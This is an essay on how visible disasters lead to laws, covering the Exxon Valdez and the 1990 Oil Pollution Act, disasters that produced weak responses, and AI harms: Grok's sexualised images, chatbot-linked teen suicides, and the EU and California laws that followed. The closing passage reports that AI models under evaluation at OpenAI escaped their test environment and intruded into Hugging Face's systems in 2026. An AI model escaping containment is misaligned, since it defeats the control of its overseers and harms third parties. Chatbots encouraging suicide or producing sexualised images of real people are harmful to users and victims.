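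The Senate passed its bill in August 1989, and the House passed its own in November by 375 votes to 5. A conference committee of members from both chambers then had to combine the two bills. In January 1990 Patrick Crow, the Washington editor of the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, wrote in *Environmental Concern Outweighs Action on Energy in Congress* that he expected agreement within a few months (Crow, 1990). The conferees did not meet until 25 April, after their staff had spent months on the easier points.

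In June, Crow wrote in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (1990) that oil lobbyists had thought the delay was giving them more time to win changes, but "delay only allowed time for more tanker accidents". That month the *Mega Borg* caught fire off Galveston and released 5.1 million gallons. NOAA's *30 Years Ago* lists ten other spills between the *Exxon Valdez* grounding and the signing of the law. Together they released about 9.7 million gallons, less than the *Exxon Valdez* alone, but they made it hard to call that accident a fluke.

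The conferees' other big dispute was over double hulls. A double-hulled tanker has a second steel skin around its cargo, so a rock that tears the outer one may not release any oil. The Senate's bill did not require double hulls, but senators on the conference committee proposed the requirement, and President Bush's administration endorsed it.

Most of the industry objected to the cost of double hulls and wanted Congress to wait for a National Academy of Sciences study due that autumn. D. T. Melitz of BP Shipping argued for better traffic control, navigation equipment and crew training instead, saying that aircraft designers try to prevent crashes rather than build planes that can survive flying into mountains. This was a serious argument, since a second hull does not keep a ship off a reef. But Congress could require both double hulls and better prevention, and a Conoco vice-president testified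 that his company favoured double hulls, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Views on Double Hulls*.

The states won the preemption dispute, and the final bill let them impose stricter liability and keep their own funds. The conferees also refused to bring the United States into two international agreements on oil spill compensation because these would have overridden tougher American laws, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S* (1990) reported. A congressional briefing in the Environmental Protection Agency's files, *Oil Spill Bill* (1990), called the outcome a defeat for the oil and shipping industries. An earlier Supreme Court ruling still stopped states from setting tanker design rules that conflicted with federal ones.

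Shippers had warned that they would avoid states with unlimited liability, and at least four barge companies stopped taking heavy oil to Maine before the bill passed. But Moorman and Stone also report an allegation that the companies were punishing Maine, Mitchell's home state, for his part in the dispute.

The Senate approved the final text 99 to 0 on 2 August, the House approved it 360 to 0 the next day, and Bush signed it on 18 August. By then few people outside the industry seem to have been paying attention. Moorman and Stone were surprised at how little the general press wrote about the Act, especially compared with that year's clean air law. Public attention had peaked more than a year earlier, so legislators were probably responding to their memory of that attention and to the risk of having opposed the bill when the next tanker accident happened.

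### What the Act required

Congressional Quarterly called the law "possibly the harshest action Congress has ever taken against the domestic energy industry" (quoted in Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, 1990). The table compares the law's main provisions with existing law or earlier bills.

| Subject | Before the spill | The 1990 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker owner's liability | $150 per gross ton under the general law; up to $60 million in the 1987 House bill | $1,200 per gross ton, and at least $10 million for tankers over 3,000 tons |
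| Federal fund | Tax of 1.3 cents a barrel approved but not in force; up to $500 million per spill in the 1986 Senate bill | Tax of 5 cents a barrel; up to $1 billion per spill |
| State law | Untouched in the 1986 Senate bill; state liability laws displaced in the 1987 House bill | Untouched |
| Response plans | A national contingency plan | Also a plan from each owner of a tanker or major oil facility for a worst-case spill |
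| Double hulls | In none of the earlier bills Jones describes | Required on new tankers; older single-hulled ships phased out between 1995 and 2015 |

The issues in the first three rows mostly predated the spill. Congress had argued about liability limits and the fund since 1975, and the clause on state law followed the position the Senate had taken in 1986. The spill led to larger dollar amounts and helped the Senate's side win. The prevention and response measures were much newer to the bill, though specialists already knew about them. Melitz complained that people had been promoting double bottoms as a cure-all since 1976, but it took an accident to get the idea into this bill.

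For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit on liability rose from $15 million to $120 million. That was still far less than the cleanup in Alaska, which cost more than $2 billion, according to E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes*, so the exceptions mattered as much as the limit. An owner lost the protection of the limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule, or if it failed to report the spill. State law could also make the owner pay more, which is why the industry cared so much about preemption.

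Several smaller provisions were clearly responses to this accident. The Act banned the *Exxon Valdez* from Prince William Sound and tightened drug and alcohol testing for ships' crews. It also set up a citizens' council to monitor the oil terminal and tankers in the sound, and required the industry to provide $2 million a year for the programme. This gave some of the local people who had witnessed the spill a permanent role in looking for future problems.

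The industry won some points too, including that the owner of the oil would not share the shipowner's liability. At the final conference meeting, Jones added a provision that had been in neither chamber's bill, a temporary ban on drilling off his home state of North Carolina.

### Whether the Act reduced spills

NOAA says that large spills used to be much more common and credits better prevention for the improvement. The Act probably deserves part of that credit, but the number of spills was already falling. Edwin Roland of Amoco Transport, testifying for the American Petroleum Institute before the Act passed, cited international figures showing that tanker spills of more than 5,000 barrels (210,000 gallons) had fallen from an average of 23 a year in the 1970s to eight in the 1980s. Roland was arguing against a strict double-hull rule and had reason to mention the decline, but because of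 that decline, a simple comparison of spills before and after 1990 would give the Act too much credit.

The double-hull rule took effect slowly. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that double-hulled ships made up 4 per cent of the world's tankers in 1990 and still only 10 per cent in 1994, so they can have contributed little to any improvement in the first few years. Higher liability could have changed owners' behaviour sooner, because an owner can slow a ship down or train its crew without waiting for a new hull. These effects are difficult to separate from those of better navigation equipment and from the earlier downward trend, so the Act's share of the overall fall remains uncertain.

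### Larger spills that changed less

The *Exxon Valdez* drew a much larger political response than the volume of its spill would predict. The volumes below are mostly from Jones, and the *Grand Zenith* figure is from Morse.

| Spill | Gallons | What Congress did about general oil spill liability |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara well, 1969 | 0.7 million | Passed the 1970 law, after this and the *Torrey Canyon* |
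| *Argo Merchant*, off Massachusetts, 1976 | 8.5 million | Both chambers passed bills, but no law |
| *Grand Zenith*, off Nova Scotia, 1977 | 8 million (cargo lost with the ship) | No separate response |
| *Amoco Cadiz*, France, 1978 | 68 million | No comprehensive law |
| Ixtoc I well, Mexico, 1979 | 125–140 million | The House passed a bill, but no law |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 10.9 million | Passed the 1990 Act |

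Other estimates for the Santa Barbara spill run to several million gallons, but even by those it was far smaller than most of the other spills. It fouled the beaches of a prosperous Californian city in front of television cameras. Over nine months, the Ixtoc well leaked more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*, and some of it reached Texas. Morse suggests that people reacted differently to spills in the Gulf of Mexico partly because the coast there was less affluent.

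The *Grand Zenith* disappeared in January 1977 with 38 crew members and 8 million gallons of oil, nearly as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in Alaska. The loss was also far deadlier than the *Exxon Valdez* grounding, which killed no one aboard. Newspapers reported the search, but there was no wreck or blackened beach to photograph. Jones left the ship out of his history of the bills. But it was also one of about ten tanker accidents that winter, so it would have had trouble standing out anyway.

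Visibility therefore explains more than volume does, but it is not enough on its own. The *Argo Merchant* repeatedly made front pages, and the House passed a bill nine months later by 322 to 59. The *Amoco Cadiz* had a company's name on its hull and ruined a famous coast. According to the sociologist Robert Brulle's data in The New Republic's *Is The Press Undercovering The Oil Spill?*, American networks gave that spill far more coverage than they had given the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill by the time of the article. Yet neither accident broke the deadlock over the states. The damage from the *Amoco Cadiz* was in France, and much of the oil from the *Argo Merchant* drifted out to sea. The *Exxon Valdez* combined heavy coverage with a ruined American coast and an American company to blame. With so few spills to compare, nobody can say which of these factors mattered most.

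### If the tanker had missed the reef

The House had voted repeatedly for comprehensive oil spill legislation before the Exxon Valdez spill. This contradicts *1990*, a page by Alyeska Pipeline, the company that runs the Alaska pipeline, which says such legislation had attracted little interest in Congress. There is a better case that some bill would have passed even without the spill. The White House had also dropped its opposition in 1984, the fund's tax needed only a law to activate it, and the Senate's main advocate for a bill had just become majority leader.

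But most of that had been true for several years without producing a law, and the committee vote of June 1989 shows that the House's negotiators still firmly supported preemption. Without a spill, Congress would most likely have failed again or passed a compromise on compensation alone, with lower limits and perhaps some restriction on state law. Such a bill probably would not have required double hulls, since the Senate left them out of its own version even after the accident. Clifton Curtis of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that had followed the negotiations, also credited the spill with much of the final bill's strength.

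Congress might not have had to wait long for another chance. Tankers worldwide were having about eight large spills a year, at the rate Roland cited, and the *Mega Borg* caught fire only fifteen months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. But the *Mega Borg* burned 60 miles offshore, and it is doubtful that a spill that far from any beach could have changed the House's position on preemption.

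## Visible disasters that produced no comparable law

Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and the *Exxon Valdez* each led to major reforms, and people still study them largely for that reason. But we can't tell from these cases how often a visible disaster leads to a law. Suppose Congress passed ten safety laws, each after a disaster. A disaster practically guaranteed a law if there were only ten disasters in all, but hardly ever led to one if there were a thousand. A list of the laws would look the same either way. Social scientists call this a selection problem, and the remedy is to also study highly visible disasters after which Congress did little.

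Even careful comparative work often starts from disasters that did change regulation. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to tighter standards. In its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they chose cases in which regulation typically did change because they wanted to know how it changes rather than whether it does. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have changed little.

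The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the East Palestine derailment and the Sandy Hook shooting all drew national attention, but Congress responded weakly or late to each. These cases show that heavy coverage isn't enough to produce a strong, timely law, and they show where the process between disaster and legislation failed. Because they were also selected, they can't be used to estimate how often disasters fail to produce such laws.

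### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. By the time engineers capped the well in mid-July, about 4.9 million barrels of oil had escaped, nearly twenty times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled.

In *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of *Policy Shock*, Carrigan counted *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles that mentioned offshore oil or gas. There were 20 in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number had fallen most of the way back to normal. Officials from the offshore regulator testified at one hearing on regulation in the fourteen years before 2010, at 13 in 2010, and at three in 2012.

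Public opinion shifted just as briefly. In March 2010, when Gallup asked Americans whether energy production or the environment should take priority, energy led by seven percentage points. In May, the environment led by 16 points. By the following March, energy was ahead again by nine points, its largest lead since Gallup first asked the question in 2001.

Under the Oil Pollution Act, the company responsible for an offshore well had to pay for the whole cleanup but usually no more than $75 million for other damage. House Democrats added drilling safety rules and unlimited liability to a federal oil leasing bill that Nick Rahall of West Virginia had introduced the previous September. The House passed it 209 to 193 on 30 July. In the Senate, Republicans opposed a similar bill, and some Democrats from oil states objected that only the largest companies could afford unlimited liability. In early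 August, Democratic leaders gave up on holding a vote. BP had already agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, which probably made lifting the $75 million limit seem less urgent. A 2012 law sent most of the water pollution fines from the spill to the Gulf states but did not make drilling safer.

So the bill lacked a majority in the Senate. Fading attention cannot fully explain this, because it did not stop the Oil Pollution Act from passing. That law had long had support in both parties, whereas the 2010 House vote split nearly along party lines.

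The region that suffered most from the spill also depended on drilling. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in May 2010, then lifted the suspension about six weeks early after the affected states joined the industry in pressing it to do so. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models a climate disaster that makes people value prevention more but also destroys wealth and forces the government to spend on rebuilding. Under some conditions in the model, a more extreme disaster makes a law to limit climate change less likely. The spill was far too small to strain the federal budget in this way, but Louisiana faced a similar conflict between preventing another disaster and protecting its economy.

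The Interior Department did much more than Congress. In October 2010 it issued rules on well design and on testing blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. It also made companies adopt a safety management standard that the American Petroleum Institute had until then only recommended. The regulator and the institute had been working on this standard since the early 1990s, but according to Carrigan it became mandatory only because of the spill. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety modelled on the nuclear industry's institute. As after Three Mile Island, the regulator already had the powers it needed for many of the reforms.

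The most visible reform split the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. Carrigan considers this largely symbolic, because the staff went on working together much as before. He also argues that a symbolic response can be useful, since this one satisfied the demand for action without committing the government to policies that the public would no longer want a year later. Here he treats the polls before and after the spill as the public's real view and the poll of May 2010 as a lapse. One could equally argue that people judged the risk best while they could see it.

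### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, derailed in the village of East Palestine, Ohio. Federal investigators concluded that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Days after the derailment, officials feared an explosion and had the chemicals in five tank cars burned off, which sent a dark cloud over the village. Pictures of the cloud appeared across the country, and Congress held numerous hearings. By a union leader's count, more than 3,100 American trains have derailed since then, and hardly any of those derailments made national news.

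Attention, an agreed cause and a bill all came quickly. Within a month, senators from both parties had introduced the Railway Safety Act. One of them was J. D. Vance of Ohio, now the vice-president. The bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee on 10 May 2023 but never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act* (2026), a press release from the bill's supporters, blames Republicans and railroad executives. It also describes the current version, which would:

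- require detectors for overheated bearings every 15 miles on average, compared with every 25 now;
- apply stricter rules to more hazardous materials, including the vinyl chloride on the East Palestine train;
- raise the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $10 million;
- require at least two crew members on a train.

The industry has fought the bill, and the crew requirement is an obvious target because it fits the accident much less well than the detector requirement does. The East Palestine train had three people aboard. Like the efficacy rule in the 1962 drug law, the crew requirement was an older proposal that a disaster helped to advance, and rail unions had wanted it for years.

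Others acted while the bill was stuck. Ohio passed its own two-person crew requirement within two months, and the Federal Railroad Administration issued a national one in 2024. The largest railroads promised in March 2023 to install about a thousand more detectors. But a later administration can repeal an agency's rule more easily than a statute, and nobody can legally enforce the railroads' promise.

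In February 2026 senators introduced a third version of the bill. A sponsor's press release, quoted in Safety+Health's *Bipartisan Railway Safety Act reintroduced in the Senate* (2026), called it "nearly identical" to the original. President Trump endorsed the bill in May, when he was seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that a House committee voted 54 to 11 that week to add it to a major transport bill. The committee then approved the whole transport bill 62 to 2.

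The Senate was slower. In July the transportation secretary asked senators to attach the rail measure either to the full transport bill or to a temporary extension of existing law. Shelley Moore Capito, who chaired one of the committees responsible, told reporters she was leaning against adding it to an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap that extended existing transport policy and gave Congress more time to negotiate the long-term bill (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). After the Democrats' large gains in the November elections, Senator Maria Cantwell, who expects to chair the Commerce Committee again, called the act "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*), but it was still not law almost four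 years after the derailment.

The 54 to 11 vote suggests that the bill could win a majority if the leaders of both chambers allowed a vote. It lacked time on the Senate floor and enough support to overcome the opposition there. An election and a convenient transport bill did more to revive it in 2026 than renewed public interest in the accident. The derailment still had a political effect after the news coverage ended, because it left behind a drafted bill and committed sponsors.

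### Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. In a Pew Research Center survey that month, 57 per cent of Americans said they were following the story very closely, a slightly larger share than for the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

Federal law required licensed gun dealers to check a buyer's background but did not require this of private sellers. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending the checks to private sales at gun shows and through advertisements. In polls, around nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers. On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour, six votes short of the 60 that the proposal needed. The National Rifle Association had lobbied against it, and 41 of the 45 Republicans voted no, along with four Democrats from largely rural states.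 (The Democratic leader also voted no, a procedural step that let him bring the proposal back later.)

The two sides disagreed about what the shooting implied. Opponents of the background check proposal pointed out that it would not have stopped the gunman, because his mother had bought the weapons legally. A ban on many semi-automatic rifles, including the type he used, was more closely related to the attack but won far fewer votes, losing 40 to 60. The National Rifle Association wanted armed guards in every school. DeLeo and colleagues describe this as common on highly contested issues. Extra attention encourages each side to flood the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solutions, which leaves less room for the other side.

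The lack of an agreed cause made it harder to build the large majority that the Senate's rules required. A majority of senators still voted for the background checks, which would have been enough to pass the Senate under simple majority rule. The proposal would then have needed to pass the Republican-controlled House.

President Obama used his existing powers for more modest steps, such as improving the records that background checks rely on. New York passed stricter gun laws within five weeks of the shooting, and Connecticut, Maryland and Colorado followed in 2013. Some other states loosened their laws. Whether a state tightened or loosened its laws depended largely on which party governed it.

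Congress did not pass a significant gun law until June 2022, a month after gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo and nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The Senate passed it 65 to 33 and the House 234 to 193. The law required more extensive checks on buyers under 21, a direct response to the attacks, as both gunmen were 18. It also paid for state crisis intervention programmes, mental health care and school safety, and created federal offences for gun trafficking. It did not require checks on all private sales. Its narrow scope probably made it possible for fifteen Republican senators to vote for it.

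### Do repeated disasters lose their force?

If people get used to a kind of disaster, each new one should do less to change the law. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* offers some evidence that attention has weakened. The study used Google searches to measure public interest over a year in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The paper proposes that the volume of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, made it harder for advocates to tell a story about a disaster that people would notice.

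This is suggestive, but the sample is small, and hurricanes vary greatly in strength and in how many people they threaten. The comparison also can't separate the effects of misinformation and polarisation from everything else that changed after 2020, and it doesn't test whether repetition itself reduces attention.

Gun legislation is some evidence that repeated disasters don't simply numb people. The United States had seen many more mass shootings by 2022 than by 2012, yet Congress passed a gun law after Uvalde and not after Sandy Hook. Repetition may make each event less shocking, but it can also add to the pressure for a law, as it did with the tanker spills. Which effect is stronger could depend on how divided legislators are.

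### The acid rain law of 1990

Balleisen and colleagues give the Acid Rain Program, part of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, as an example of regulation without a preceding crisis. Coal-burning power plants release sulphur dioxide, which forms acids in the air that can fall hundreds of miles away and damage lakes and forests. The harm built up over decades. The programme aimed to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. It gave power companies a limited number of tradable permits, so that those able to cut emissions cheaply would cut more.

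During the 1980s President Reagan opposed acid rain controls, and Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Democrats and came from the coal state of West Virginia, kept acid rain bills from reaching a vote. Then George Bush, who had promised during his campaign to act on acid rain, became president, and George Mitchell replaced Byrd as majority leader. Permit trading, which the Environmental Defense Fund had promoted, reduced the expected cost. Congress approved the final Clean Air Act amendments in October 1990, by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate.

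The same Congress passed both laws within three months of each other, so some of the Oil Pollution Act's strength may have come from a Congress and a president unusually willing to pass environmental laws, rather than from the *Exxon Valdez* spill. However, the House committee's vote for preemption after the spill suggests that this willingness had limits.

The acid rain programme shows that Congress can regulate a serious danger without a sudden disaster, but not that it can do so without public knowledge. Scientists published their findings, the Canadian government complained for years about American pollution, and newspapers covered the subject heavily. Another part of the same amendments, on chemical accidents, did respond to disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak.

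Heavy coverage of a disaster is therefore not enough to produce a law, and a law can pass without a disaster. Congress noticed all three of the disasters that changed little, and members had bills to vote on, but the bills failed in the Senate, where a determined minority can block a bill that most members support. The 1962 drug bill and the 1990 oil spill bill faced no such minority by their final votes. A visible disaster seems to help most when the remaining opponents are few or would find it embarrassing to vote no. The three failures and the acid rain law don't show whether Congress would regulate a danger known only to officials and the responsible company, because the public knew of the danger in every case.

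## AI harms with identifiable victims and the laws that followed

Harms linked to AI have already led to new laws, some within a year. Around the turn of 2026, a chatbot posted large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children on a social network, and the European Union banned the tools that make such images. In 2024 and 2025, two American teenagers died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. In both cases, people outside the developer could identify the victims and had evidence that the developer did not control.

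### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and girls. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

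They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children from a random sample of 20,000 images. Its figure was higher partly because it used a broader definition that included swimwear. Its estimate of more than 23,000 images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could have shifted it by about a fifth in either direction.

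Neither count needed xAI's cooperation. The *Times* got its data from a firm that collects public posts, and X and xAI did not answer its questions. Victims could find the pictures themselves, and some replied to Grok under them. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* reports that xAI answered "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked about images of children. The pictures were still on X, so this answer probably persuaded few people.

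The cause was also unusually clear, since a user's request and Grok's picture often appeared one above the other. Critics mostly blamed Musk and xAI for building the feature into a large platform and leaving it on, rather than the users who had typed the requests. By 2 January French ministers had reported X to prosecutors, and India's IT ministry had given the company 72 hours to explain itself, according to a timeline by Futurism. Officials learned of the images at about the same time as the public, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

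On 8 January, X limited image requests to paying users. The following week, it said Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Users of Grok's separate app and website could still generate sexual images in private, as Conger and colleagues noted later that month, and nobody outside the company could count those images.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

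The EU's AI Act of 2024 did not include tools for undressing people in photographs in its list of prohibited uses of AI. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts that an app for this purpose had already appeared in 2019, and that California and Virginia soon passed laws against sexual deepfakes. One forum, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023.

European politicians were also worried about the problem before the scandal. In November 2025 the European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025), a non-binding resolution, called AI nudity apps a significant threat and asked the European Commission to "urgently address" them, but it did not propose a ban. A week earlier the Commission had published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act. The bill did not yet include a ban either. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) lists later deadlines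 and lighter paperwork among its main changes, but nothing on nudification.

| Date | Step towards the ban |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus, without a ban |
| Late December to early January | Grok posts millions of sexualised images on X |
| 15 January 2026 | 57 members of the European Parliament call for a ban |
| 13 March | The Council, which represents national governments, adds a ban to its version |
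| 18 March | Two parliamentary committees add one to theirs |
| 7 May | Negotiators agree on a joint text |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it |
| 27 July | The amended law enters into force |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

Negotiators thus reached agreement a little over four months after the scandal began, although companies then had until December to comply.

Spain and the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament have both claimed credit for the ban. The Government of Spain's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) says Spain proposed it in January because of Grok, with French support. Greens/EFA's *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* attributes the ban to a Green amendment and says the group "had to push hard against Conservatives". Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that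 the politicians leading the bill through Parliament had left a ban out of their first draft. However, the 57 members who called for a ban in January came from the centre-right as well as the left, so the resistance did not strictly follow party lines.

Some of the argument was over whether existing law already covered the problem. The Commission was investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content. In March it told members of Parliament it had concluded that the AI Act did not ban such systems, even those that generate child sexual abuse material (The Irish Times, *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law*, 2026). That conclusion made it hard to argue that a new ban was unnecessary.

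The timing of the scandal also helped supporters of the ban, because they could attach it to a bill that was already in progress and had a deadline. Strict rules on "high-risk" AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the omnibus postponed them. Lawmakers meant to adopt it before that date, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The rail safety bill's sponsors tried something similar with transport legislation in Washington. A separate amendment would probably have taken much longer, given that the original AI Act took about three years. Parliament's final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, was on the whole package, so it is little evidence of how much support the ban had.

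The EU could have added the ban without a scandal. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited uses every year, a routine check of the kind McCubbins and Schwartz call police-patrol oversight. But the Commission missed its first deadline, in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). By the time it published a review identifying the gap, negotiators responding to the scandal had already agreed to close it, which is an example of fire-alarm oversight.

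The law bans the sale and use of AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, a company can still sell an image generator that has adequate safeguards against such use. The ban therefore covers general tools with poor safeguards, as Grok was, as well as dedicated nudification apps. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

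Enforcement has started slowly. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). A week earlier, 81 members of Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. This is a sensible step, since many people find the apps through app stores and search engines.

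### Two deaths and the parents' evidence

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the company had drawn her son in with addictive features and sexual content, and that the chatbot had encouraged him moments before he died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him to end his life.

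Both families had read their sons' conversations with chatbots. Their lawyers quoted the messages in the complaints, which are public, and news outlets then quoted them too. Without those messages, the parents would have known only that their sons used a chatbot a lot. The companies also had copies, but they could not stop the families from publishing theirs.

The messages showed what the chatbots had written, but not how much it contributed to either death. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and no court had decided either case when California's legislators voted. Two sets of messages also could not show how common such conversations were. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute made this point at a conference covered in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026). He said it took whistleblowers and internal company studies to produce enough evidence to act on social media, and that evidence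 about chatbots is even harder to get because the conversations are one-to-one. A parent can discover what happened to one child, but finding out how common it is requires looking across all users, which only the company can do.

### California's companion chatbot law

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced Senate Bill 243 on 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia appeared with Padilla at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The bill was already well advanced when the Raines sued on 26 August. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam's death. Just over two weeks after the Raines sued, the Assembly had passed the bill 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3.

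In September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots, and Garcia and Adam's father testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, a little under a year after Garcia's lawsuit and seven weeks after the Raines'. The second death probably made a no vote or a veto harder to defend, though it cannot explain why the bill existed. The tanker accidents that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill had a similar effect.

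The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Its main requirements are:

- An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish the details.
- It must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they could reasonably think otherwise. Users it knows to be minors must get this reminder, and a suggestion to take a break, at least every three hours.
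- It must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law requires a protocol for companion chatbots but cannot guarantee that the protocol works. Garcia therefore overstated the law's effect when she said it ensured that a companion chatbot could not talk to a child about suicide. The right to sue may matter more, since it gives other families a way to make failures public.

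The law also requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The reports must include the number of times the operator referred a user to a crisis service and a description of its protocols. This is much less than the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts, which Padilla's office says the reports cover. A high number of referrals could mean that many users are in distress or that the company is good at noticing those who are.

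Some technology groups and some child-protection groups opposed the bill, according to SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025). On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Kefauver's drug bill likewise passed without the parts the industry disliked most.

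New York had passed a similar law earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), although Padilla's office called California's the first of its kind. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, US senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors nationwide. The companies also made changes that the California law did not require. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November.

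### Children, visibility and the reach of the laws

Both laws passed quickly compared with the oil spill bill, partly because the evidence was visible and partly because the victims in both cases included children. At the conference Bracy covered, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". Few legislators want to explain a vote against protecting children from sexual abuse or suicide. They might have acted more slowly on an equally visible AI failure that cost a bank money.

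In a November 2025 resolution, Parliament warned about nudity apps and said that AI tools such as companion chatbots had already contributed to tragedies, including suicides. Both put children at risk, but only the image tools, which caused a scandal in Europe weeks later, ended up on the AI Act's list of prohibited uses. This suggests that the scandal mattered, but the evidence is weak because nudification tools have almost no legitimate use and are much easier to ban than chatbots.

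The two laws protect users and the people shown in images, but they barely cover models still in development. SB 243 applies to companies that offer a companion chatbot to someone in California, and it exempts bots used only for internal research. The EU ban covers systems that companies sell or people use, and only for two kinds of content. Neither law would require a developer to report a model that escaped its controls during testing, as happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of 2026. California addressed such dangers in a separate law, SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before SB 243.

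## The 2026 incidents that began inside AI developers

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating internally got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach is the nearest real test of whether a failure inside a developer can lead to a safety law, though an imperfect one because the failure did not stay inside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected and publicly disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

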